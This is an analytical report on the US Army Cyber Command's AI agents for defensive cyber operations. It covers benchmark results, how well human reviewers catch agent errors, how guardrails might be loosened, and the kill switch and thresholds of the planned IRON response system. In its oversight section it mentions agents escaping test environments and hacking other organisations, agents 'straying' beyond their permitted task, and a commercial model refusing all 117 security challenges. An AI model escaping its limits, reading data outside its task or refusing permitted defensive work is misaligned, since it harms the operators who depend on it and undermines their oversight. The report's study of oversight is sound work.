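This is the published test closest to a CPT's hunt, and the result is very poor. But the score counts individual events, and a hunting team needs to find intrusions. An agent that flags 38 of an intruder's 1,000 traces may give an analyst plenty to start from, provided it hasn't also flagged thousands of harmless records. The answer key came from existing detection rules, so an agent could also have received no credit for finding something suspicious that no rule covers.

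The source also has a commercial interest in the result. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* links the test to Simbian, a company that sells AI for security teams. Simbian argues that a model needs a sophisticated harness, which is easier to sell if models do badly without one. According to SecurityBrief, the company says it has reached 95 per cent accuracy on customers' networks. That number means little without a definition of accuracy, because if 95 alarms in 100 are false, a program that dismisses every alarm is 95 per cent accurate but detects no attacks.

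False alarms were the main problem when researchers from Google and two American universities tested five models on logs from 51 short scenarios, some of them entirely harmless (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*). In one set of data, every model identified all five attacks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless log excerpts as malicious, and even the models with the fewest false alarms flagged 12. Unusual names and bursts of activity tended to trigger the false alarms.

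Twelve false alarms in 145 pieces is a rate of about 8 per cent. Each piece was up to 400 lines long, and an ordinary computer in that data produced about 17 pieces a minute. At that rate, an agent that read everything would raise more than one false alarm per machine per minute. The researchers intended the models to examine only selected logs after an alert, so the number of false alarms would depend heavily on which logs were selected. The missing false-alarm rate for Panoptic Junction matters because even a low rate can produce many false alarms when an agent reads a large volume of logs.

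The models did worst at spotting an intruder's movement from one machine to another, the kind of evidence that revealed the intruder in the logistics example. Of the 19 such movements in the same data, the best model found seven and GPT-5 found one. When a model did identify an attack correctly, its explanation was usually accurate, which would save an analyst some time. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

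### Removing the intruder

A CPT also has to clear the network of intruders. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this task using ten cloud computers that the researchers had broken into themselves. The agents received a frozen copy of each machine's disk, alerts and scan results, then wrote reports on the intrusion and a plan for repairing the damage. Other AI models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints that security experts had prepared.

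Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 23 models, averaging 72.4 per cent across detection and planning. No model found every problem and planned all the repairs on any one machine. All of them were better at finding problems than at planning repairs, GPT-5.5 by nearly 35 percentage points. The agents tended to propose the obvious first repair and leave out the rest.

That pattern is dangerous because intruders usually leave several ways back in, such as a scheduled task that reinstalls their program. On average, the models detected 75.4 per cent of the intruders' files and other direct traces, but only 58.8 per cent of the ways back in. If a team deletes the malicious program but misses the scheduled task, the intruder returns, now knowing that somebody is looking. The agents in the test couldn't discover such a failure because they worked on a copy and never carried out their plans.

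### Agents that learn by playing

The agents in these tests run on language models. Another kind of defensive agent is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly defends a simulated network. It earns points when the network keeps working and loses them when the attacker makes progress, and training gradually adjusts the program to favour moves that lead to higher scores. Researchers often compare such agents in the CAGE challenges, which are public competitions in simulated network defence.

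According to Dotterrer and colleagues, these agents are good at quick tactical choices, such as which machine to isolate or which firewall rule to change. But their inputs and possible actions are normally fixed before training. If an agent has learned to watch 20 machines and the Army connects five more, somebody has to retrain it. If the Army buys a new tool for isolating machines, somebody has to change the agent's design before it can use the tool. The agent also can't explain a choice in words, so the network's owner has difficulty judging whether to allow it.

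A language model can read a new kind of log or the description of a new tool as ordinary text, which is useful for a visiting team on a network it has never seen. But language models are slower and cost more to run, and they sometimes make things up or get stuck. In the Canadian tests, the smallest model ran out of turns on 63 per cent of the questions, often because it kept running the same command.

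Both kinds of agent have been tested on the second CAGE challenge. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, reports that an agent based purely on a language model matched the strongest reinforcement-learning entry without retraining. This is impressive because the reinforcement-learning agent had trained in such a simulator. But the challenge is a simplified game, and the result shows only that both agents are good at it.

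Several groups have built hybrids of language models and trained agents. The language model could sensibly read the evidence and decide what to protect, while the trained agent makes the fast moves. ARCYBER's agents are almost certainly based on language models, since Eubank talks about tokens and harnesses.

### Official tests and field evidence

Official evaluations of AI models' cyber abilities have mostly tested attack. Kassianik and colleagues place the UK AI Security Institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview among evaluations that cover hacking puzzles, multi-stage attacks on practice networks, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Such tests are useful to a government worried about attackers, but they are a poor guide to which model to put on a defensive team. On a set of 39 hacking challenges, Kassianik and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8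 solved 76.2 per cent. On the defensive questions, Opus 4.8 did better, scoring 93.9 per cent to GPT-5.5's 81 per cent. Memorised answers may explain some of that difference, but it would still be unwise to infer a model's skill at one from its skill at the other.

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), another survey, points out that defence has fewer tests. It also warns that developers can tune a model to a fixed set of tasks without making it better at the job.

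There is very little evidence from working security teams. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) describes an agent that a company uses every day to research threats. The study found that language models can cut analysts' workload substantially, but still struggle to identify an attacker's techniques and to select the relevant reports without missing some or including too many. Reading reports about attackers resembles the all-source analyst's job more than the host analyst's.

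Deason and colleagues also mention a 2024 lab study by Oniagbi, in which language models helped junior SOC analysts sort alerts faster and with less mental effort. The models helped most when the analyst stayed in charge. A good field study of agents would compare teams with and without them over several months, and count missed intrusions as well as hours saved. ARCYBER could run one with its 17 mission elements, but it hasn't published such a study.

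### From a test to the Army's network

Most of these tests are easier than real hunting in some important ways. Nearly all of them contain an intrusion to find, while an agent on a real network will spend most of its time looking at logs with no intruder in them. Jajodia and colleagues assume that the evidence is intact, but a real intruder may have deleted it. The scenarios are also short. Those of Anand and colleagues last between a few seconds and 36 minutes, because having models read the logs of a slow attack would cost too much. The attacker in a recording also can't react to the defender.

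Other differences make the tests harder than the real work. The agents start out knowing nothing about the network and can't ask an administrator whether the nightly updates are normal. They usually have a simple, general-purpose harness and can take only a limited number of steps. An agent that has worked on the Army's network every day for months, with a harness built for it and a person to consult, could do much better than its test score.

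So the scores can't be converted into a success rate for ARCYBER's agents, but the order of difficulty probably carries over. Agents did well with a precise question and a good starting point, less well at planning a complete repair, and worst at open-ended hunting. An Army network is unlikely to reverse that order, because a live network has even more unusual but harmless activity that agents could mistake for an attack.

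The tests also score models against an answer key rather than comparing them with soldiers. People who have thousands of alerts to read also miss things, so an agent that finds 60 per cent of what it should may be worse than a good host analyst but better than a tired one.

### From frontier models to the command's own

Nearly all the best results above belong to commercial frontier models, which ARCYBER says it has avoided. The command may use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them, or smaller commercial ones. In three of the tests, the choice made a large difference:

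| Test | Best commercial model | An open-weight model | A small model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues (average reward out of 1) | 0.606, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.302, Qwen 3 235B | 0.085, Phi-4 14B |
| Jajodia and colleagues (average share of questions answered) | 82%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49%, DeepSeek Reasoner | 7%, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Kassianik and colleagues (share of points) | 94%, Claude Opus 4.8 | 78%, DeepSeek v4 Pro | 38%, GLM 4.7 Flash |

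The gap is narrowest in the newest test. That may mean open-weight models are catching up, but the leaked answers make it hard to be sure.

Letting a weaker model work for longer doesn't seem to make it match a stronger one. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, DeepSeek v4 Flash used its tools more than seven times as often as Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 73 per cent. Doubling its budget raised that to only 73.9 per cent. A defender who has missed the important record gains little from more searches in the wrong place. On the hacking challenges, however, a larger budget helped the same model a good deal.

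A better harness helps more. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, a list of lessons from earlier investigations and some similar examples. Its average score rose from 0.165 to 0.311, above the 0.26 that the full-sized GPT-4o scored without such help. Jajodia and colleagues found that GPT-4o ran out of room for text in 11 of their 25 incidents, and solved this by having a model summarise the logs first. Task Force Lexington builds its own harnesses, so it could make similar improvements without paying for a frontier model.

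Small models can also beat larger ones on narrow tasks. When Anand and colleagues converted one set of logs into a more compact form, the best smaller model beat the best larger one on three tasks out of four. Each task included only five attacks, so the result could be luck, but it fits the command's practice of giving each agent a single work role.

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) leaves out the malware questions in *CyberSOCEval* because even a shortened question takes about 32,000 tokens, and its models had been trained on no more than 8,000 at a time. A hunt through a depot's logs would need far more tokens than that.

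Commercial models sometimes refuse to do this work. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking challenges, and its safeguards interrupted five of 93 attempts at the defensive questions. Results can also change under the same model name. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4 per cent of the defensive points in one run and 78.8 per cent in a later one. OpenAI had verified the researchers' account before the later run, but they couldn't tell whether this contributed to the drop. ARCYBER would avoid such changes by running its own copy of a model.

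The models in the table's middle column all come from Chinese companies. US Cyber Command wants to be able to use models from any country, but ARCYBER hasn't said whether it would let a Chinese one search the Army's network. If it wouldn't, it has fewer models to choose from than the table shows. Llama 4 Maverick, an American open-weight model, averaged 0.290 in the test by Wu and colleagues, slightly below Qwen and less than half the best commercial score.

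## How do people oversee the agents?

Eubank says people at ARCYBER watch the agents work, check what they produce and take responsibility for every risk. The command wants to relax this supervision as the agents prove reliable. Experiments suggest that people who check AI systems miss many errors and often don't realise it, which makes it harder to know when an agent is reliable.

### In the loop and on the loop

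In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. The U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* describes this kind of arrangement, in which NimbusAI identifies a threat in the Army's data, and a soldier assesses it and decides how to intercept it.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. On the division's logistics network, for example, an agent might disconnect a laptop as soon as the laptop starts encrypting shared files. An analyst would see the alert and could reconnect the laptop or stop the agent before it disconnected others. The analyst can limit the damage from a mistake, but only after the agent has made it.

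In August Eubank said people were "in and on the loop as we operate, defend and attack", according to AFCEA. In October he said all work was human-in-the-loop. The command may have tightened its rules in between, or he may have been using the terms loosely. An agent could hardly do six months' work in two days if a person had to approve every search. The October statement is easier to believe if people approve changes to the network and check finished results, while the agents search by themselves. The searches would then be human-on-the-loop at most, by the usual definitions.

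### Who sets the limits

ARCYBER pairs agents with operators, and their teams check in daily. It also holds a daily meeting about guardrails, which Eubank described in August. For each risk, the group asks whether a person or an agent should handle it, and up to then it had always chosen a person. Eubank said the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf".

In practice, that should mean an agent can recommend disconnecting the shipment database, but an officer decides whether stopping the suspected intruder is worth delaying the shipments. If the suspected intruder turns out to be a software update, the officer is responsible for the delay.

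It is unclear what the command's governance board has allowed so far. Ceder calls unsupervised work a "possibility", which suggests that no agent works alone yet. He also writes that the board considers whether an agent should "continue" a task without human intervention, which could mean that some already do, but the first reading fits Eubank's October statement better. The command hasn't said who sits on the board, what evidence the board asks for or whether it has ever withdrawn a permission. Nor has it said whether the agents' builders, who have an interest in seeing them work with less supervision, have a vote.

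The rules for human operators are a sensible basis for the guardrails, since many of those rules presumably came from mistakes on real networks. However, they were written for people, who work more slowly than agents. An analyst who wrongly thinks that an intruder controls the clerks' accounts might disable three of them before a colleague objects, while an agent with the same permission could disable 3,000. An agent with human permissions therefore needs an extra limit on how much it can do, and how fast, before a person checks its work.

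### Six reviewers for one agent

An agent that works *v* times as fast as a person produces *v* days' worth of human work in a day. A reviewer who checks work *r* times as fast as a person could do it gets through *r* days' worth in a day, so each agent needs *v*/*r* reviewers. Eubank's comparison of two days with six months makes *v* about 60. If checking is ten times as fast as doing the work, each agent needs six full-time reviewers.

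If each of the 17 mission elements had one such agent, they would need 102 reviewers in total. The real number is probably lower, because agents spend time waiting for data and few tasks are likely to become 60 times faster. Task Force Lexington has about ten people, although other staff could share the reviewing.

If people check everything, the gain per person in the formula is *r*, whatever *v* is, so a faster agent doesn't raise it. Six reviewers get through the work of 60 people, or ten each. An agent twice as fast would need 12 reviewers, who would still get through the work of ten people each. The Army would therefore gain more from results that are easy to check, such as findings with links to the original log records, than from a faster agent.

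When agents produce more than people can review, the quality of review may get worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation". Reviewers begin to trust the output too much, they approve requests without thinking after seeing many of them, and eventually they may lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. This can happen well before anything visibly fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar "approval fatigue" among people who repeatedly click to let an agent continue. It also argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can see what the agent is doing without relying on the agent. An analyst who reads only the agent's summary of the logs doesn't have that independent view.

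Reviewers can save time by checking only some of the agents' work. The table below uses an invented example in which an agent produces 1,000 results a day and 20 of them are wrong. Fifty of the results are proposed changes to the network, and eight of those are wrong. The last column assumes that reviewers notice only 39 per cent of the errors in the work they check, the rate in an experiment described below.

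| What people review | Results checked | Reviewers per agent | Errors caught by perfect reviewers | Errors caught at 39% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 1,000 | 6 | 20 | 7.9 |
| A random 10% | 100 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Every network change and a random 5% of the rest | about 98 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 3.4 |

Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often an agent goes wrong. One day's sample has about a 12 per cent chance of containing no errors, but the estimate would become fairly accurate over a few weeks. Sampling is much less useful for stopping any particular error. If an agent made a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 results, a 10 per cent sample would miss it nine times out of ten.

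In this example, risk-based review catches far more errors for the same effort, because people look at every change that could disrupt the network. Most of the other 12 errors get through. On a hunt, many of those would be missed intrusions, which don't look risky. The agent reports that it found nothing at the depot and asks for no permission, so the result gets the lowest priority for review. To find such errors, ARCYBER would have to plant intrusions on the network, which its red team could do, and count how many its agents miss.

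### How often do reviewers notice?

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for instance by approving the disconnection of a healthy server. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

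In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most like supervising an agent. They gave each of 36 people a coding agent and six Python programming tasks. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in another third it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the rest it had a "silent" defect that passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and let them read the code, test it or question the agent for as long as they liked.

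They caught 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If careful checking also takes twice as long on a network, *r* falls from ten to five and each agent needs 12 reviewers.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true drop could be much smaller. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for anyone supervising a good agent, because a good agent produces long runs of correct work between failures.

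Advanced programmers caught 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners caught 17 per cent, though the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. These results suggest that ARCYBER should use its best analysts as reviewers, but they are also the people it can least spare.

A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

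The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they already had a favourable view of AI.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own jobs. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where workers earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in. Host analysts have much better reasons to look carefully, because they will have to deal with any intruder they miss, but they also have to keep it up for months, which a short experiment doesn't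 test.

The evidence on soldiers is mildly encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets changed theirs in 14 per cent of these cases and the civilians in 23 per cent. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch if the adviser was described as extensively tested, but it made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI system or a human.

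The paper concludes that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggests their training as a possible reason. The cadets were also better at the task, which could explain some of the difference, because people who are good at a task have less reason to take advice. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Still, the cadets' response to the adviser's testing is useful to ARCYBER. If operators give more weight to an adviser that has been thoroughly tested, the command should show them how each agent did in its tests, including what it missed.

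As the agents improve, their reviewers may get worse at catching the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A better agent can still leave fewer errors after review. If an agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 60 per cent of its errors, 4 per cent of its results are wrong after review. If a better agent is wrong 2 per cent of the time and complacent reviewers catch only 20 per cent of its errors, 1.6 per cent are wrong after review. But the command shouldn't assume that reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors.

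*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. But a reviewer who does this has to repeat most of the work, which brings *r* close to one, so an agent with a *v* of 60 would need nearly 60 reviewers. ARCYBER could do this only for a small sample or for the most serious decisions. Explanations from the AI system can make over-reliance worse, unless they make the answer much easier to verify than to work out.

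### Trust between analysts and agents

There is much less research on security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that few studies examine how a system's signals of confidence change analysts' decisions, particularly where one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. This applies to a Cyber Protection Team, because missing an intruder usually does more harm than wasting an hour on a false alarm.

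*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes how analysts came to trust CyberAlly, an AI assistant for security teams. At first they manually checked every alert it suggested. As it proved accurate, they began to step in only when necessary. The team automated routine jobs, such as sorting suspicious emails and isolating individual machines, and kept people in charge of critical incidents. ARCYBER seems to be planning much the same progression. The account is positive, but it mainly shows that the analysts became more comfortable with the assistant. That doesn't show they would catch its mistakes, since the programmers who missed silent defects were also comfortable.

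ARCYBER could measure whether its analysts' trust in the agents is justified. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) logged "decision reversals", cases where an analyst changed their first judgement of an alert after reading the AI's explanation. If the command mixed in alerts with known answers, it could count how often analysts abandoned a correct judgement after reading an agent's explanation and how often they corrected a wrong one.

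In a paper on agents in cyber operations, Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute reviewed research on trust. They report that an agent's ability to explain itself is among the strongest influences on whether people trust it, and that explanations work best when the agent also states its confidence. But too much explanation can overload people in high-risk work, and cybersecurity teams tend to miss or ignore explanations outside the channels they already use. If the human team talks in a chat room, the agent's reasons should probably appear there rather than in a separate dashboard.

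They also found that people forgive a machine's mistakes much less readily than a colleague's, and that the usual ways of repairing trust between people work poorly with AI. They want designers to give agents tested "trust-repair strategies" to use after an error. This is dangerous if an agent apologises convincingly but still has the fault, because its operators would be safer continuing to distrust it.

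Dotterrer and colleagues worry mostly about too little trust, which delays adoption, while most of the experiments found too much trust. Both could happen in one team. Operators may rely on an agent too heavily until it makes an embarrassing mistake, and then refuse to use it for jobs it does well. Dotterrer and colleagues also describe a dilemma about how much to check, but don't solve it. The Army loses the speed it wanted if people verify every action, but errors build up unnoticed if they verify too rarely.

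### Loosening the limits

In April, Eubank asked his staff to develop a "risk acceptance continuum" that would make urgency, as well as the agents' progress, a reason to loosen the guardrails. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, suggested that during a conflict with many cyberattacks "perhaps there's a different risk appetite" than in peacetime, according to Breaking Defense. The Army doesn't appear to have published the continuum, so it is unclear which limits would change or who would decide when a situation was urgent enough.

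The case for more autonomy in war is that people can't review agents' requests fast enough when attacks come in large numbers. An officer who needs five minutes to judge a request can handle 12 an hour, which is enough if only five an hour arrive in peacetime. If a salvo of attacks produces 60 an hour, the queue grows by 48 every hour, and by the second hour many approvals come too late to matter. The officer could keep up by approving requests without reading them, but would then not really be overseeing the agents.

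People under stress aren't always better judges than machines. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down.

The argument against is that an agent's peacetime performance is a poor guide to how it will perform in a war, when the Army would most want to rely on it. In a war, parts of the network may be down, logs may be missing and administrators may be doing unusual things in a hurry. An agent that has learned what normal peacetime activity looks like could mistake this for an attack. An enemy who knew that the agents had more freedom could also try to provoke them into disconnecting the Army's own machines. Wrongly disconnecting a logistics network also does more harm when units are fighting.

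Which argument is stronger depends on the action. The case for wartime permissions is strong for actions that are quick to reverse and that the agent has practised on a damaged, confusing network, but weak for those it has done only in normal conditions. The command should therefore decide and rehearse these permissions in advance, and should not grant them just because an agent has behaved well in ordinary work.

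The same doubt applies to the gradual loosening in peacetime. Good behaviour on easy tasks is some evidence about harder ones, but an agent can do well on easy tasks and still fail on hard ones. In published tests, agents that could answer precise questions about a known intrusion did much worse at open-ended hunting. Dotterrer and colleagues cite attacking agents that succeeded on simulated networks and then found nothing on live company networks. Bad behaviour on easy tasks is strong evidence, so an agent that ignores its limits while sorting software updates should not be trusted with the domain controllers.

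The guardrails also make an agent's record look good. An agent that can only read logs will never disconnect the wrong server, however poor its judgement. Each time the board removes a limit, the agent can do something new, and its clean record doesn't show how it will use that ability. A new soldier's record doesn't show how the soldier will handle a first promotion either, but commanders have long experience of how soldiers do.

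Errors that reviewers miss also make an agent's record look better than it is. If an agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time and its reviewers notice 39 per cent of the errors, the board sees an error rate of about 2 per cent. The board might then reduce supervision of an agent that is wrong more than twice as often as it appears to be.

ARCYBER could get much better evidence while people still approve everything. For each new permission, the agent would record what it would have done, and the command would compare that with the decision of an analyst who hadn't seen the agent's answer. Some cases should be planted so that the right answer is known. The board could then grant one permission at a time and take it back if the agent did worse on the live network.

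### Has no agent strayed?

Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point". By then, several AI companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. ARCYBER's agents have narrower jobs and probably run on less capable models, so a better record would not be surprising.

"Strayed" presumably means that an agent went outside its permitted network or task. It can't include ordinary mistakes, because Eubank says that agents make those and go back for retraining. The worst cases would be fairly obvious, such as an agent on a private company's server, but others would be easy to overlook. For example, an agent searching a mail server for a malicious attachment might read officers' messages when its task covered only the attachments, and its final report could still be correct.

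To know that this hadn't happened, the command would need:

- a written definition of straying, made before anyone looked at the results;
- a complete log of every action, which the agent can't edit;
- somebody other than the builders to compare the log with the agent's orders;
- tests that give agents an opportunity to stray, such as a password left where an agent will find it but has no permission to use it.

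The Army's August solicitation for commercial defensive agents required a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action, DefenseScoop reported. ARCYBER hasn't said whether the agents Task Force Lexington built keep one.

Even a perfect log would cover only the 54 days between Eubank's August and October remarks. If 17 mission elements worked every day, that makes 918 element-days. When nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by the same one-in-20 standard used earlier for the agents' test cases. That gives an upper limit of about 0.33 per cent a day for each element, or roughly 20 incidents a year across all 17. If the command notices only 39 per cent of incidents, the upper limit rises to about 50 a year. The true number may well be zero, but two months without a recorded incident would not be enough to establish that.

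So far the public has only Eubank's word for this. He may be right, and he can see evidence that outsiders can't. ARCYBER could make the claim much stronger, without revealing anything about its defences, by publishing how it defines straying, how many missions it has checked and whether anyone outside the task force did the checking.

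## What may an agent do to the network without asking first?

Judging by Eubank's public remarks, ARCYBER's agents still need a person's approval before doing anything risky to a network. Project Griffin could change that. The Army wants companies to use the project to supply agents that respond to attacks as well as detect them, in a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON).

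Lawrence reports that Task Force Secure will run Griffin under a lieutenant colonel, separately from Task Force Lexington's work on its own agents. Eubank's statement that none of the command's agents have strayed is therefore no evidence about IRON, because he made it before the Army had announced the suppliers.

### From detecting an attack to responding

A tool that wrongly reports an intruder wastes some of an analyst's time, but if it also disconnects the machine it flagged, a depot may lose a day's shipments.

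Antivirus programs have long quarantined suspicious files without asking, but they mostly act on one machine at a time. The Army wants IRON to weigh alerts from many sources and choose among several responses. The call for solutions, as reported in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, describes a "core decision-making context filter". Context matters because the same event can be harmless or dangerous. If an account copies a program to 40 machines at midnight, for example, IRON would need to know whether the administrators had planned an update.

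It is less clear how independent the system will be. Brandon Pugh said in August that the agents should respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. He added that autonomy raised policy and legal questions. The call already asks for an "autonomous" system that carries out defensive actions automatically. Both could be true if the Army buys a system that can act alone but at first requires a person to approve its actions.

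### How IRON would handle an alert

The published descriptions give roughly this sequence:

1. Sensor feeds come in. IRON reads security alerts from the Army's part of the DODIN in near real time.
2. IRON judges them. It has to separate real threats from false alarms and attach some measure of confidence to the result.
3. The confidence determines the level of response. Army and Pentagon administrators set the thresholds, so a weak suspicion might justify only a temporary block, while a strong one might justify cutting off a machine.
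4. IRON sends a command to a "policy enforcement point", an existing security tool that can carry it out. DefenseScoop gives two examples, the endpoint management system Tychon and Microsoft's Defender antivirus software.
5. IRON creates or updates a service ticket, the kind of record that IT staff use to follow a repair.

The fourth step limits IRON to actions that its connected tools can carry out. Those tools already have deep access to the Army's machines, so IRON could do a lot on its first day. The solicitation calls for a "zero trust" design, which assumes that an intruder may already be inside the network. If the Army applies that to IRON too, each tool should check IRON's commands and reject any that IRON isn't permitted to give.

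Intelligence Community News describes a slightly different sequence, in which IRON starts to analyse the context only after malicious behaviour or "anomalous conditions" have met set thresholds. So there may be two kinds of threshold, one for deciding which alerts deserve attention and another for deciding what to do about them.

According to DefenseScoop, the commands cover seven functions "for now", ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching. The public accounts don't list all seven, but isolating a host (cutting a machine off from the rest of the network) is probably one of them, since the call gives it as an example of a defensive action. It is unclear whether the Army also asked for commands to stop a program or quarantine a file, which tools of this kind can often do.

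The tickets are a good idea because the people who will have to deal with a mistake already use them. If a depot reports that it can't reach the shipment database, an administrator can look up what IRON did and why. But under the call, tickets cover only the actions IRON takes, so an attack that it wrongly dismisses wouldn't produce one. To find out whether the thresholds are too strict, the Army would also need a record of the alerts that IRON dismissed.

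### Where to set the threshold

As with Panoptic Junction, even a low false-alarm rate could bury the real alerts, to a degree that depends on the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a network produces 10 million events a day and that 100 of them are malicious, each from a separate attack. The table shows the results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Malicious events detected | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Attacks missed |
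| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 99% | 0.1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.001% | 95 | about 100 | 49% | 5 |
| Strict | 80% | 0.0001% | 80 | about 10 | 89% | 20 |

At the loose threshold, a system that acted on every alert would take a wrong action on the network about seven times a minute. At the strict threshold, it would make about ten mistakes a day but let 20 attacks through.

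With response tiers, IRON could act alone on the 90 alerts that pass the strict threshold and send people the 105 that pass only the middle one, 15 of which are real. Checking those 105 at five minutes each would take a person just under nine hours a day. If IRON also sent people everything above the loose threshold, they would have about 10,000 alerts to check. That would take 834 hours a day, or more than 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts, and they would find only four more attacks. The middle threshold is clearly the better choice here, though with worse detectors there might be no good middle option.

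The missed attacks matter less if each attack leaves several traces. If five traces were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of missing all five would be 0.03 per cent. Real traces aren't independent, though. For example, an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password can make everything they do look like maintenance.

The same threshold is also more trustworthy when there are more attacks. On a quiet day with one malicious event, the strict threshold produces 0.8 real alerts on average and ten false ones, so about 93 per cent of IRON's automatic actions would be mistakes. When there are 10,000 malicious events, it produces 8,000 real alerts and still about ten false ones. This is a better argument for giving agents more freedom in wartime than urgency alone, provided the confusion of war doesn't raise the false-alarm rate.

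IRON's confidence scores could mislead people for the same reason. About nine in ten alerts with a score of 90 per cent should turn out to be real. If a company set the scores using test data full of attacks, they would probably be far too high on a quiet network. The Army should check the scores against weeks of ordinary traffic before it lets them trigger anything.

### How sure is sure enough?

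The right threshold also depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *B* the damage prevented by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the harm done if the alert is false. Acting at once is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose that wrongly isolating a clerk's laptop would lose two hours of work, while waiting for an analyst would let a real intruder do damage equal to 38 hours of work. The threshold is 2/40, or 5 per cent. If wrongly isolating the shipment database would lose 900 hours and waiting would lose 100, the threshold is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent. IRON should therefore isolate the laptop on a fairly weak suspicion, but isolate the database only when nearly certain of an intrusion.

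*B* covers only the damage done while IRON waits. If an officer could decide about the database twice as fast, cutting that damage to 50 hours, the threshold would rise to about 95 per cent. Faster decisions by people would therefore weaken the case for letting the agent act alone. A good undo function would strengthen it. If it cut the harm from a mistaken isolation to 100 hours, the threshold for the database would fall to 50 per cent.

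The formula treats each action separately, which is fine for one laptop. If IRON isolates every laptop at a depot on the same bad evidence, the harm far exceeds the sum of the individual delays because nobody there can work around it. The Army would need a cap on the total number of automatic actions as well as a threshold for each one. The public accounts of the solicitation don't mention such a cap.

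### Stopping IRON

DefenseScoop reports that administrators have three manual controls. They can set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds. A "master kill switch" lets them stop pending autonomous actions at the higher response tiers within seconds, and an "undo" function lets them reverse commands IRON has sent to the security tools.

The word "pending" suggests that some serious actions will wait briefly before they take effect. If so, a person could veto them, but doing nothing would count as approval. This human-on-the-loop arrangement would work only if somebody was watching, because IRON's actions could take effect while an officer was away for a minute.

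A kill switch that works in seconds may still be slow compared with software. If IRON sent 20 commands a second and the switch took five seconds, 100 commands would get through first. The description also covers only the higher tiers, so temporary firewall blocks might continue after somebody pressed the switch. Enough of them could stop a depot's work as effectively as isolating its servers. The Army may have dealt with this elsewhere in the requirements, but it should test the switch during many rapid low-tier actions as well as on a single serious one.

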